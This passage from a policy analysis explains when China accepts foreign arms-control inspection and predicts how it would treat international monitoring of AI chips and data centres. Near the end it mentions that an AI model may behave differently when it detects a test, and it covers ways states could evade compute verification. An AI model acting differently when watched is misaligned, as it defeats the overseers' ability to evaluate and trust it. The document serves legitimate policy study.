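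Accounts of the talks conflict on whether China offered to open its own facilities. A source told CNN that China had first raised the idea of reciprocal visits, and that the two sides had discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). The Trump administration was also pushing for visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026)). But on 9 October senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that China had not proposed reciprocal visits.

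Their denial came the day after Yeaw repeated the accusation at a public event at the United Nations, in a presentation several diplomats called "confrontational". Beijing may not have wanted to appear to concede under pressure, or the CNN source may have overstated an exploratory remark. Laboratory visits would reveal little about the June 2020 event. Any evidence would be in the rock at Lop Nur, and no Chinese official has publicly offered to let foreigners examine it.

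## When Beijing accepts foreign inspection

China has let OPCW inspectors into a military research institute, but it has reportedly refused to let anyone put seismic sensors near Lop Nur. The best predictor of such decisions is what an outsider could learn at the site besides whether China is complying with the treaty. Trade, equal treatment and reputation also matter, but they better explain why China joins a verification system than what it lets inspectors do.

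The table compares the six cases using the five questions that determine how intrusive a check is.

| Check | Who picks the place | Notice | Can China block it? | What outsiders can learn | Who gets the data | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemical inspections | OPCW, from China's own list | 24 to 120 hours | No | Equipment, records, a few samples | OPCW, in confidence | Accepts them, wants fewer at some plants |
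| Abandoned Japanese weapons | China and Japan, usually after a Chinese report | Work planned months ahead | Not the inspections, but destruction needs its consent | Number and type of shells | Japan, China and the OPCW | Wants more |
| Challenge inspections (none so far) | The accuser | 12 hours before landing, up to five days before entry | Only with 31 of 41 votes | Whatever managed access allows | OPCW and its members | Accepted the rule, wants penalties for abuse |
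| Test-ban on-site inspections (not yet possible) | The accuser | Up to six days | Yes, unless 30 of 51 members approve | Tremors, gases, soil, possibly debris from drilling | All members | Accepted after winning a higher threshold |
| Monitoring stations | Fixed by the treaty | None needed | In practice, by cutting the link | Tremors, sound, radioactivity | Beijing first, then all signatories | Connected late, stopped for a year, resumed |
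| Extra checks at Lop Nur | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Yes | Small explosions, possibly traces of old tests | Open to negotiation | Reportedly refused sensors; accounts of talks on visits conflict |

The search of the Yinhe was the closest China has come to a challenge inspection, but it followed no agreed rules.

Who chooses the site predicts China's acceptance of inspection better than how much advance notice it gets. China is most comfortable with inspections at sites it declared or reported itself. The length of notice explains little, since China accepts as little as 24 hours at its military laboratory yet worries about challenge inspections at undeclared sites, even though these could leave it five days to prepare. The choice of site doesn't explain everything either, because China agreed to the location of every monitoring station on its territory and then left finished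 stations unconnected for years.

### Military weakness

A country with a small nuclear force risks more by revealing it than a country with a large one. An enemy that knew where a few hundred warheads were might destroy most of them in a first strike, while a much larger force could survive an attack even if its locations were known. If this concern drives Beijing, we would expect it to resist inspections that expose its nuclear forces, tolerate others, and open up as its forces grow.

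Wu Riqiang, who studies arms control at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports part of this argument. Wu (2019) pointed out that China's deterrent relies on concealment and mobility, so the inspections that the United States and Russia accept under their treaties would undermine it. China then had about 290 warheads, compared with 3,800 for the United States and 4,350 for Russia.

China lets inspectors see its chemical plants and the chemical shells Japan abandoned on its territory, neither of which reveals anything about its nuclear warheads. An inspection of the Lop Nur test site could expose how well those warheads work, even though the site's location is well known and no missiles are hidden there. China had carried out only 45 tests when it signed the test ban, compared with 1,050 by the United States, and Wu (2025) argues in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*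 that the treaty locked in the gap. According to Gill and Medeiros, Chinese military leaders were reluctant to share information in the 1990s partly because it might reveal weaknesses.

Weakness also gave China a reason to delay the test-ban talks. Gill and Medeiros, citing Sun Xiangli, a physicist at a Chinese weapons institute, report a view inside the weapons complex that China was "not technically ready" to sign. They suggest that China's early positions on inspections helped stall the talks while testing continued, and note that China dropped its main objections soon after announcing in June 1996 that it would test only once more. But China kept up the dispute over the voting rule after its last test, so a wish to gain time for testing cannot explain that dispute.

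Fear of exposing military secrets does not explain China's handling of the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations well. China sent no data from any station until 2014, even though data from an air filter in Guangzhou would not help an enemy locate its missiles.

The prediction about growth has also failed so far. By Wu's figures, the Chinese stockpile grew from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, with most of the increase after 2019. China connected its stations and obtained five certifications before this expansion and has obtained only one since. In 2023 the United States offered China and Russia reciprocal observation at test sites. Neither replied, according to Kendall, Saveleva and Yuan in a collection of research papers from the CTBTO (2026), which China helped to fund.

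China's official position on nuclear secrecy has not softened either. In its November 2025 white paper, published in full by China Daily, the State Council says that countries should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and "in accordance with their national conditions", and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era* concludes that China still treats opacity as a crucial part of deterrence.

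Supporters of the weakness explanation can reply that 600 warheads is still far fewer than the United States has. Wu adds that Chinese strategists worry about whether their forces could survive a first strike, which depends on American missile defences and precision weapons as well as the size of China's arsenal. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, blamed American "hostile policies" for China's need to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, as Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. These replies are reasonable, but they make the explanation hard to refute unless someone says in advance how strong China would have to be before it became more transparent.

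*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, a 2019 University of Maryland chapter, argues that past progress in arms control did not result from China matching some American capability.

### One-party secrecy

China may resist inspection because the Communist Party controls information by habit and conviction, regardless of whether openness would weaken China militarily. Wu gave this view some support in 2019, attributing China's lack of transparency to political and cultural traditions rather than security concerns. Wu therefore thought China could reveal much more about its nuclear forces without endangering itself, though it could not accept American-style inspections.

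Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a Chinese approach to arms control that developed because China was the weaker nuclear power. This approach puts building up China's forces and keeping them secret ahead of reassuring others. The two accounts are compatible if weakness created a habit of secrecy that outlasted some of its original causes. In that case, China's arsenal could grow for years before its officials changed their minds about inspections.

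One-party rule has not changed while China's responses have varied, which is the main problem with using it as an explanation. The same party has accepted hundreds of chemical inspections, let Japanese engineers work on its territory and held back data from earthquake sensors. Differences in how the party governs might explain more. A report by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that recent political changes under Xi Jinping have made China's nuclear policy less coherent and less closely tied to its security needs. But the inspection record shows no clear shift. Under Xi, China connected its stations, stopped sending their data for a year, and then resumed.

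Democracies have resisted inspection too. Israel and India, like China, pressed for tight limits in the test-ban talks. Both had small nuclear programmes to protect, so their behaviour is more consistent with military weakness than with regime type. Neither factor explains why the United States, with the most powerful armed forces in the world, passed a law in 1998 letting the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection. But these governments all had something valuable to hide near the places that inspectors might visit.

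### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory from this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but anything else it reveals may help the inspecting state attack or outcompete its rival. An agreement needs a level of inspection that catches cheating without revealing too much, and sometimes none exists.

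In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. The first state will keep its promise if it stands to lose more by cheating than it could gain:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined gain from keeping the deal, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed, k is the cost of the programme, and δ is the weight governments give to the future. The model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known at once, so the term in brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light.

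As an invented example, suppose the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success, the deal is worth 10, the programme costs 1, and governments value the future as much as the present. If a successful cheater would gain 40, monitoring must catch at least 62.5 per cent of attempts. If the gain is only 20, catching 12.5 per cent is enough. Monitoring therefore has to be more effective for weapons that would change the balance of power more.

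That sets the minimum level of inspection, while the maximum depends on what inspectors learn by accident. The inspecting state could use that knowledge to attack or build up its own forces, and the inspected state could shut the inspectors out and start arming. If these two options are together worth more than the deal, at least one side will abandon it.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find an acceptable deal, however tempting cheating was. Deals are difficult because inspections can also expose other secrets kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worst at military sites and in closed states, which have more to hide from foreign and domestic enemies. One-party rule may therefore be only part of the explanation.

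Their example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections mainly at his palaces and at the security service that protected him, because inspectors there could learn how to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which it no longer had. But there is no evidence that inspectors threatened the party's hold on power in any of the six Chinese cases.

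Democracies have also resisted intrusive inspections. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s, the United States concluded that it could not accept its own proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The final treaty worked partly because American experts found a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the details of other missiles.

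One weakness of the theory is that outsiders usually judge how dangerous an inspection seemed from what governments said about it, so they may call an inspection too revealing simply because a government refused it. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using internal documents. No comparable Chinese documents are public, so anyone applying the theory to China has to estimate the danger of an inspection from the site itself.

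#### A chemical plant

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. The equipment and ingredients in a flame-retardant plant, for example, might also serve a weapons programme. This makes the plant harder to monitor, because inspectors have to go inside to check what it produces.

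OPCW inspectors learn little at a chemical plant that would help an attacker. The plant's other secrets are mostly commercial, and the OPCW must keep them confidential. Coe and Vaynman list a neutral inspecting body as one way to verify compliance without exposing military secrets, provided that both sides trust it. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq, and precedents like that make governments doubt such a body.

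The minimum level of inspection that other governments would accept is probably low as well. Chemical weapons would add little to the power of a country that already has nuclear weapons, so these governments can tolerate a system that reaches most Chinese plants only once in several decades. A wide range of inspection levels would therefore suit both sides, and the theory correctly predicts that China would accept inspection.

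The military laboratory is a harder case, and the inspection rules deal with it by keeping the inspectors' task narrow.

#### A nuclear test site

Whether inspectors need to enter Lop Nur to identify a nuclear test depends on the size of the explosion. Stations outside China can identify a large one. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar arrangement in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited large warships because spies and newspapers could easily count them. Monitoring from abroad does not require access to Lop Nur, which helps to explain why China could accept a better station in Kazakhstan.

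Inspectors would have to get closer to the test site to rule out very small tests. Their search could reveal the layout of the tunnels, and radioactive debris could reveal details of how older weapons were designed. Managed access can protect some of this information, but the soil or rock samples that provide the best evidence would also contain the most sensitive information. For the smallest tests, there may be no level of inspection that satisfies both China and the United States.

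Seismic sensors should be easier for China to accept than inspectors. Like the missile sensor, they measure one thing, and they cannot photograph a tunnel or collect debris. China's reported refusal therefore counts against the theory, unless the sensors would reveal more than they appear to. They might record experiments with conventional explosives, which the treaty allows. Better knowledge of how the local rock carries seismic waves could also help foreign scientists recalculate the yields of old Chinese tests. These secrets seem less valuable than the ones an inspection team could find.

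The theory is no better at explaining the years without station data, because the stations posed little danger to China. Bureaucratic caution or a lack of urgency may explain that delay better than strategy does.

### Economic stakes

China had a strong commercial reason to join the CWC, but the CTBT offers no comparable trade benefit. If commercial interest determines how readily China cooperates, it would cooperate readily under the CWC and slowly under the CTBT, as it has done.

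Money also matters in some of the other cases. Japan pays for the removal of its old weapons, and the crew of the Yinhe could not deliver their cargo until China and the United States settled the dispute. China also had an economic reason to stop testing. Gill and Medeiros report that Japan, which had suspended its grants to China, considered suspending soft loans as well, which made up most of its official funding for China. After China signed the test ban, the two governments began negotiating a loan package worth about $5.3 billion, and Japan said in March 1997 that it would restore its grants. The timing suggests the money mattered, but does not prove that Beijing signed to get it.

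Commercial interest can explain why China accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules as a whole, but not why it objects to particular parts of them. China must accept both routine and challenge inspections to remain a member, so the same trade depends on both. Yet it cooperates with routine inspections and tries to restrict challenge inspections.

### Equal treatment

Chinese officials often say they object to unequal rules, a view older than either treaty. In its statement after its first nuclear test in 1964, China called the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests a "big fraud", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* Wu similarly explains China's lasting suspicion as a response to seeing the United States and the Soviet Union finish the tests they needed and then propose limits that would bind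 countries still catching up.

The test-ban negotiations fit this account closely. China objected mainly to evidence that only a few countries could gather and to monitoring that singled out test sites. Routine chemical inspections also follow common rules, although the yearly limit on inspections happens to favour countries with large industries.

China is less consistent about insisting on identical obligations when unequal ones suit it. It wants more checks on Japan's work at the abandoned chemical weapons sites, where only Japan has to clean up. This position is easy to defend, since Japan left the weapons there.

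The unanswered American offer of reciprocal observation in 2023 is a more serious problem, because both countries would have opened a test site. China's reported refusal to allow sensors near Lop Nur is also more serious, since the United States allows them near its own site. Beijing could argue that equal access is still unfair to a country with a smaller arsenal and far less test data. But if "equal" can mean either equal rules or equal effects, China can call almost any proposal unequal.

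Ratifying the CTBT would be a clearer test of whether China accepts foreign inspection. Sha Zukang, China's negotiator in the 1990s, said in 2014 that China's legislature had hesitated to ratify the treaty largely because of the United States, according to Kendall, Saveleva and Yuan in the CTBTO collection. Sha expected China to ratify if Washington did.

### Reputation

In *Social States*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston gives the best-known account of how reputation affects China's arms control policy. He studied Chinese diplomats in four international security forums between 1980 and 2000, including the test-ban talks, and asked why they cooperated when doing so did not increase China's material power.

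Johnston examined three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy other members because they are unsure how to behave. In social influence, they cooperate to win approval and avoid embarrassment, even if their opinions have not changed. In persuasion, they come to believe that cooperation is right. The difference matters for inspections because a government that only wants approval has less reason to cooperate when nobody is watching.

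China's decision to sign the test ban looks more like social influence than persuasion. Gill and Medeiros found that the foreign ministry stressed China's image as a responsible great power, while much of the weapons community wanted more tests. Political leaders sided with the foreign ministry, but the public arguments were about China's national interests rather than a new belief in shared security. The University of Maryland chapter likewise argues that progress did not depend on Chinese officials learning to think about arms control like Americans.

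Other episodes fit the same pattern. In August 1995 a regional security forum urged its members to publish statements of their defence policy, and about three months later China issued a white paper on arms control that contained little new information. China also takes foreign diplomats to see the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China, where openness improves its image. When China's monitoring stations stopped sending data in 2018, hardly anyone outside the system noticed, so staying silent did it little harm.

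Reputation has limited influence on China when it thinks something more important is at stake. China began reporting its arms trade to a UN register in the early 1990s but submitted no reports in 1998 or 1999, in protest at the United States listing its own weapons exports to Taiwan. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of Johnston's book, Olson (2012) notes that Johnston also discusses cases that might disprove the theory, such as China's refusal to sign the treaty banning landmines.

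The evidence is also dated. Olson points out that Johnston relied mainly on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001, when China was new to many of these institutions and eager to repair its image after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. A richer and more powerful China may care less about Western criticism, or more about the opinion of developing countries. Declaring support for the test ban's monitoring system helps China's image and requires almost nothing of it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did so again in 2025, when only six of the country's 11 stations were certified.

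### Why these cases cannot settle the question

China has cooperated more under the CWC than under the CTBT, but the treaties differ in too many ways to tell why. The CWC is in force, protects trade and keeps its findings confidential, while the CTBT is not in force, touches on nuclear secrets and shares its data with every member.

The next table shows what each explanation would lead one to expect.

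| Check | Weakness | One-party secrecy | Economic stakes | Equal treatment | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemical inspections | Accept | Resist | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Abandoned Japanese weapons | Accept | Resist | Accept | Unclear | Accept |
| Challenge inspections | Resist | Resist | Accept | Unclear | Accept in public |
| Test-ban on-site inspections | Resist | Resist | No prediction | Resist if based on national intelligence | Accept in public |
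| Monitoring stations | Accept | Resist | No prediction | Accept | Accept if others notice delays |
| Extra checks at Lop Nur | Resist | Resist | No prediction | Accept if reciprocal | Accept if refusal is costly |

Explanations based on China's weakness and on one-party secrecy both predict resistance to inspection at Lop Nur, so that case cannot distinguish between them. China's acceptance of chemical inspections is evidence against the simplest version of the secrecy explanation. Coe and Vaynman's theory makes many of the same predictions as the weakness explanation, but differs mainly in predicting that strong countries will protect their secrets too. The American record supports this prediction, but China's record alone cannot test it.

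Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China accepted challenge inspections that go ahead unless the Executive Council stops them. It later insisted that inspections under the test-ban treaty should need approval from that treaty's own Council. The search of the Yinhe had taken place in between, nuclear rather than chemical secrets were at stake, and the test-ban treaty offered fewer trade benefits. Any of these differences, or all three together, could explain the change, so it is hard to isolate one cause.

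Several cases are also weak evidence by themselves. No challenge or test-ban inspection has ever taken place in China, so the first table records only what China has said about such inspections. The six cases are not independent either, because many of the same ministries and some of the same people dealt with several of them. Better tests would include a Chinese military site where inspection brought large trade benefits, or a civilian industry where it brought none. Comparing China across several treaties with India, which has a small nuclear arsenal but competitive elections, would help separate the effects of weakness from those of regime type.

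### Conditions for acceptance

The record supports six claims about when China accepts inspection. They are expectations, and future events could prove each of them wrong.

1. China will accept routine inspections of civilian sites that it has declared itself, if other major powers follow the same rules and the inspectors keep commercial information confidential. A refusal in another industry with few military secrets would count against this.

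2. If a rival can choose a military site for inspection, China will try to narrow the rule, both while negotiating it and afterwards. It may still accept the rule as part of a larger agreement that it values. The claim would be wrong if China supported such inspections in a new treaty without seeking a vote, a delay or limits on evidence.

3. At a military site, China will accept an instrument that measures one thing sooner than a team of inspectors. This follows from Coe and Vaynman's theory, but the reported refusal of sensors near Lop Nur already counts against it. If China allowed visits to the tunnels and still refused the sensors, the claim would be wrong.

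4. China will be slower to cooperate when delays bring no penalty and little publicity, even if the check reveals almost nothing sensitive. One way to test this would be for the CTBTO to publish how much data each station sends. If public attention made no difference to China's remaining certifications or to later interruptions, reputation would matter less than the earlier cases suggest.

5. A larger arsenal will not by itself make China more open. It would have to reveal more as its arsenal grew, without any change in American policy, to disprove this. Wu expects Chinese strategists to take more interest in reducing nuclear risks once they believe that their forces can survive a first strike, so American restraint on missile defence would provide a further test.

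6. China will ratify the CTBT if the United States does. If China still held back, its complaints about unequal treatment would look more like an excuse. Ratification would not show that China was ready to allow sensors near Lop Nur, because the treaty does not require any there.

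## What the record predicts for monitoring AI computing power

China would probably let foreign inspectors count the chips in commercial data centres that it had declared, provided the United States accepted the same checks. It would be much less willing to let them search a site that the United States had picked. These predictions are hypothetical because no treaty yet limits AI chips.

Compute monitoring means checking how many AI chips a state has, where they are and what they are used for. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train an advanced AI model, and only a few companies can make these chips. Chips are therefore much easier to track than software.

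### What a host would have to accept

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

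Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would continuously track how the chips are used, through inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips. Operators would declare their computing jobs, and monitors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched.

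According to an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but chips that securely report their own location need more research and are at least two years away.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, with the others as backups. But until researchers solve a long list of problems, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers.

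| Measure | Closest precedent | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Declared chemical plants | The host writes the list | Short visits would not be enough |
| Continuous reports from chips or sensors | Test-ban monitoring stations | The host can cut the link | Stations abroad cannot fill the gap |
| Searches of undeclared sites | Challenge inspections | The accuser names the place | The draft gives China a veto |
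| Satellites and other intelligence | National technical means | States gather their own evidence | A satellite cannot see what a chip is computing |

The predictions below assume that China and the United States have agreed to limit large training runs under rules that bind both equally. This is a big assumption, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement is missing. The percentages are rough judgements based on a few cases.

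### Counting chips in declared data centres

The draft's rules for data centres resemble those for chemical plants. In both cases, the host lists its sites and inspectors check the list. The draft also suggests using the CWC's standard that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an airport within 12 hours.

Counting chips also reveals little about what the owner does with them. Inspectors at China's military chemical laboratory can similarly check the size of the reaction vessels without learning about the institute's other research.

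Periodic visits would work less well at large data centres than at chemical plants, because the operator of a large data centre can break the rules very quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ calculations. Larger clusters would take far less time if the time falls in proportion to the number of chips.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the banned total | Could outsiders find the site? |
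|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes |

The last column follows Scher and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and suggest that a search for secret data centres might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 chips.

Many chemical plants get five days' notice of an inspection. With that much notice, a site that can complete a banned training run in 28 hours could finish one before inspectors arrived. To prevent this, they would have to stay permanently or leave cameras and sensors behind. China's experience with chemical plants offers no precedent for either, since routine inspections last at most 96 hours.

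Another difficulty is that Washington could use the register's serial numbers to find out which American chips had reached China despite US export controls, and perhaps through whom. The OPCW keeps what it learns about companies confidential, but the draft treaty would have its technical body pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments.

China would probably (about 75 per cent confidence) declare its large commercial data centres and admit inspectors to count chips at scheduled times, if an international body kept the registers confidential and Washington could not use them to enforce export controls. If China refused mutual counting on those terms, this prediction would be wrong. China is less likely to accept permanent foreign inspectors (about 40 per cent confidence). If it offered to host them, this estimate would be too low.

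### Reports from chips and sensors

A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can't make the chip seem closer than it is. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could put it in a different device and make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

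China has already objected to the idea of chips that send information to foreigners. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

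The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips to prevent smuggling to China. In November 2026 the Senate was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. An industry group had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. Beijing had denounced the bill and two related measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

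In both cases, China was objecting to tracking that only the United States would control, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to a mutual system in which both governments had inspected the devices. But it suggests which parts of such a system would cause trouble. The draft treaty, for example, includes remote switches that could disable chips, and the Chinese regulator feared something similar in 2025.

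Chinese law is another reason to send reports through Beijing. Under the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. They must also pass a government security assessment before exporting data that officials class as important. A treaty could create an exemption, but it would be simpler for a Chinese office to receive the reports first, as one already does with readings from the test-ban stations.

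A power meter is the closest equivalent to a seismometer because it measures one thing and does not read the owner's files. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could work out from power use alone what the chips were doing if a government was trying to deceive them. A device that reads the data passing between chips would reveal much more, but that data would include the owner's most valuable secrets.

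One promising compromise is to limit the connections between chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link is fast enough to send users a model's written answers, but too slow for the group to train a large model efficiently with other groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the model. In this respect the limit resembles the sensor used under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

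China would probably accept power meters and connection limits if its engineers helped design them and the reports went through a Chinese office. It would probably reject chips that report directly to foreign servers. There is about a 70 per cent chance that both predictions are right.

Delays are also likely, since China faced no penalty for those at the test-ban stations. Without a penalty, there is about a 60 per cent chance that reports from Chinese data centres would begin at least a year late. This prediction would be wrong if full reporting began on the agreed date. The draft treaty would penalise delays by requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use the monitors could not verify. An idle data centre loses money every day, so its owner would have a reason to restore the reporting link.

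### Searching for undeclared chips

The draft's challenge inspections are modelled on the CWC's, but the voting rule is very different. The draft's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to a search. China could therefore block any search of its own territory.

That is more protection than China has under the CWC or asked for in the test-ban talks, because in both cases it would need other governments' help to prevent a search. The draft also limits searches to 20 a year in each country and lets the inspected government approve the inspectors.

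Once both governments had agreed to a search, however, it would be quicker than one under the CWC. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could inspect people as well as vehicles leaving it. To remove 10,000 chips in that time, the host would have to take away about 1,250 servers, if each held eight chips. It could remove the evidence of what the chips had been doing much more easily. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and a trillion weights at one or two bytes each take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

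The search could therefore show that China had hidden chips, which would itself break the treaty, but might not show what it had trained on them. Chemical inspectors have an advantage here, because traces of a nerve agent or its breakdown products can remain after the weapon is gone.

If another draft allowed searches without China's consent, there is about an 85 per cent chance that China would seek at least one of a vote in favour of each search, limits on the evidence, and penalties for abuse. This prediction would be wrong if China supported such a text without demanding any of them. China accepted searches without its consent under the CWC, so it might do so again as part of an agreement it valued.

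There is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody would search an undeclared site in China during the agreement's first ten years. No member has requested a challenge inspection under the CWC in 29 years, even though the convention's rules make such inspections much harder to block.

### Satellites, hacking and informants

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Satellites can photograph the buildings and measure their heat. Governments can also study the power grid, trace chip sales and recruit informants.

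China could do little to prevent satellite photography. It would also have less reason to object to it than it did in the 1990s, because it could now check on American data centres the same way.

The draft, however, defines national technical means much more broadly, to include "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, and forbids governments from interfering with each other's use of them. Read literally, this would require China to promise not to interfere with American hacking aimed at verifying the agreement. The draft requires these activities to respect generally recognised principles of international law, but the test-ban treaty contains the same condition, and China still declared its opposition to espionage when it signed. The two governments could easily repeat that dispute.

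The whistleblower rules would be harder still for China to accept. The draft would forbid China from punishing citizens who, in good faith, told the other side about a secret data centre, and would require governments to offer them asylum. Neither the CWC nor the test ban required anything comparable of China. China would probably find the draft's interviews with researchers easier to accept, because the draft would let a researcher's home government oversee them, and a Chinese representative already attends every interview at chemical plants.

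China would probably tolerate satellite evidence as grounds for a search but demand that hacked files and informants' reports be excluded (about 80 per cent confidence). If it accepted the draft's definition without conditions, that would be evidence against this prediction. China would probably also reject the whistleblower rules (about 90 per cent confidence). That prediction would be wrong if China signed the text unchanged.

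### A commercial data centre and a military one

If a Chinese cloud company and the Chinese army each had a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, either could complete a banned training run in 28 hours. The technical case for monitoring both would be equally strong, but the political case would be very different.

| Measure | Commercial data centre | Military data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration and chip count | China declares it and admits inspectors on a schedule | China omits it or negotiates a special agreement |
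| Continuous reporting | Power meters and connection limits, reporting through Beijing | Power readings at most |
| Search for hidden chips | Seldom needed, since inspectors already visit | China uses its veto |
| Satellites | Confirm the building's size and whether it is running | Show the same things, but the army's purpose remains secret |

China can accept inspectors at a military site, as it has at its military chemical laboratory, but checking a few quantities there is enough to satisfy outsiders. Counting the chips at the army's data centre would not show whether they were being used to plan logistics, break codes or train a banned model.

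Scher and colleagues foresee this problem, and their draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less access for foreigners. They admit that some governments might consider different rules for different sites unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also put the banned work at these sites, because inspectors could see least there. Limiting the connections between chips would help, but it would also prevent the army from using its data centre for many legitimate tasks.

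The chance that China would declare any military data centre is about 35 per cent. If it declared one and let foreigners count the chips, this estimate would look too low. The United States might well refuse to open its military sites too, in which case a Chinese refusal would be weak evidence about China in particular.

### How far the comparison holds

Critics of talks with Beijing cite its conduct in arms control as a warning. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, they expect China to use talks mainly as a pretext for complaining about export controls. But arms control may be a poor guide to AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that past inspections offer "only limited guidance". Unlike chemical weapons, AI models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model may behave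 differently when it detects a test.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues the opposite, based on the hardware. The most advanced AI projects depend on huge, visible and expensive buildings. Many steps in making their chips involve only one to three companies, whereas sensitive nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* adds that verification technology let rivals cooperate on nuclear weapons without naive trust.

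This reply works well for counting chips but less well for judging models. An inspector can find a data centre without understanding the AI inside it, but has to know much more to decide whether a model is dangerous. China's record is therefore a better guide to how it would treat inspectors and sensors than to whether it would let foreigners test its models.

Even for hardware, the comparison has weaknesses. Inspectors rarely visit most Chinese chemical plants, but only a few data centres can train the most advanced models, so each would face constant attention. Some of these data centres may also work for the armed forces, which would let Beijing treat a commercial building as a military secret.

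Companies would worry about theft too. Inspectors at a chemical plant might learn part of a production process, but someone who copied a model's weights would have most of the product. Monitors can reduce this danger by counting chips and checking cables without reading any data. Theft becomes much harder to prevent once they need to know what the chips have computed.

Monitoring from abroad is also less useful for AI than for nuclear tests. The station in Kazakhstan recorded the 2020 tremor near Lop Nur without China's help. No sensor outside China could detect whether a data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions. Heat and power use might show only that the centre was in use. If China cut off reports from its data centres, other governments would therefore lose far more information than they did when its seismic stations stopped sending data.

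Monitoring would also have to become stricter every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, so after three years 37 chips could do what once took 1,000. Chemical inspectors don't have this problem, because the lethal dose of sarin stays the same. The draft would restrict research to stop these improvements, but those restrictions would be even harder to verify.

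#### China's weaker position in computing

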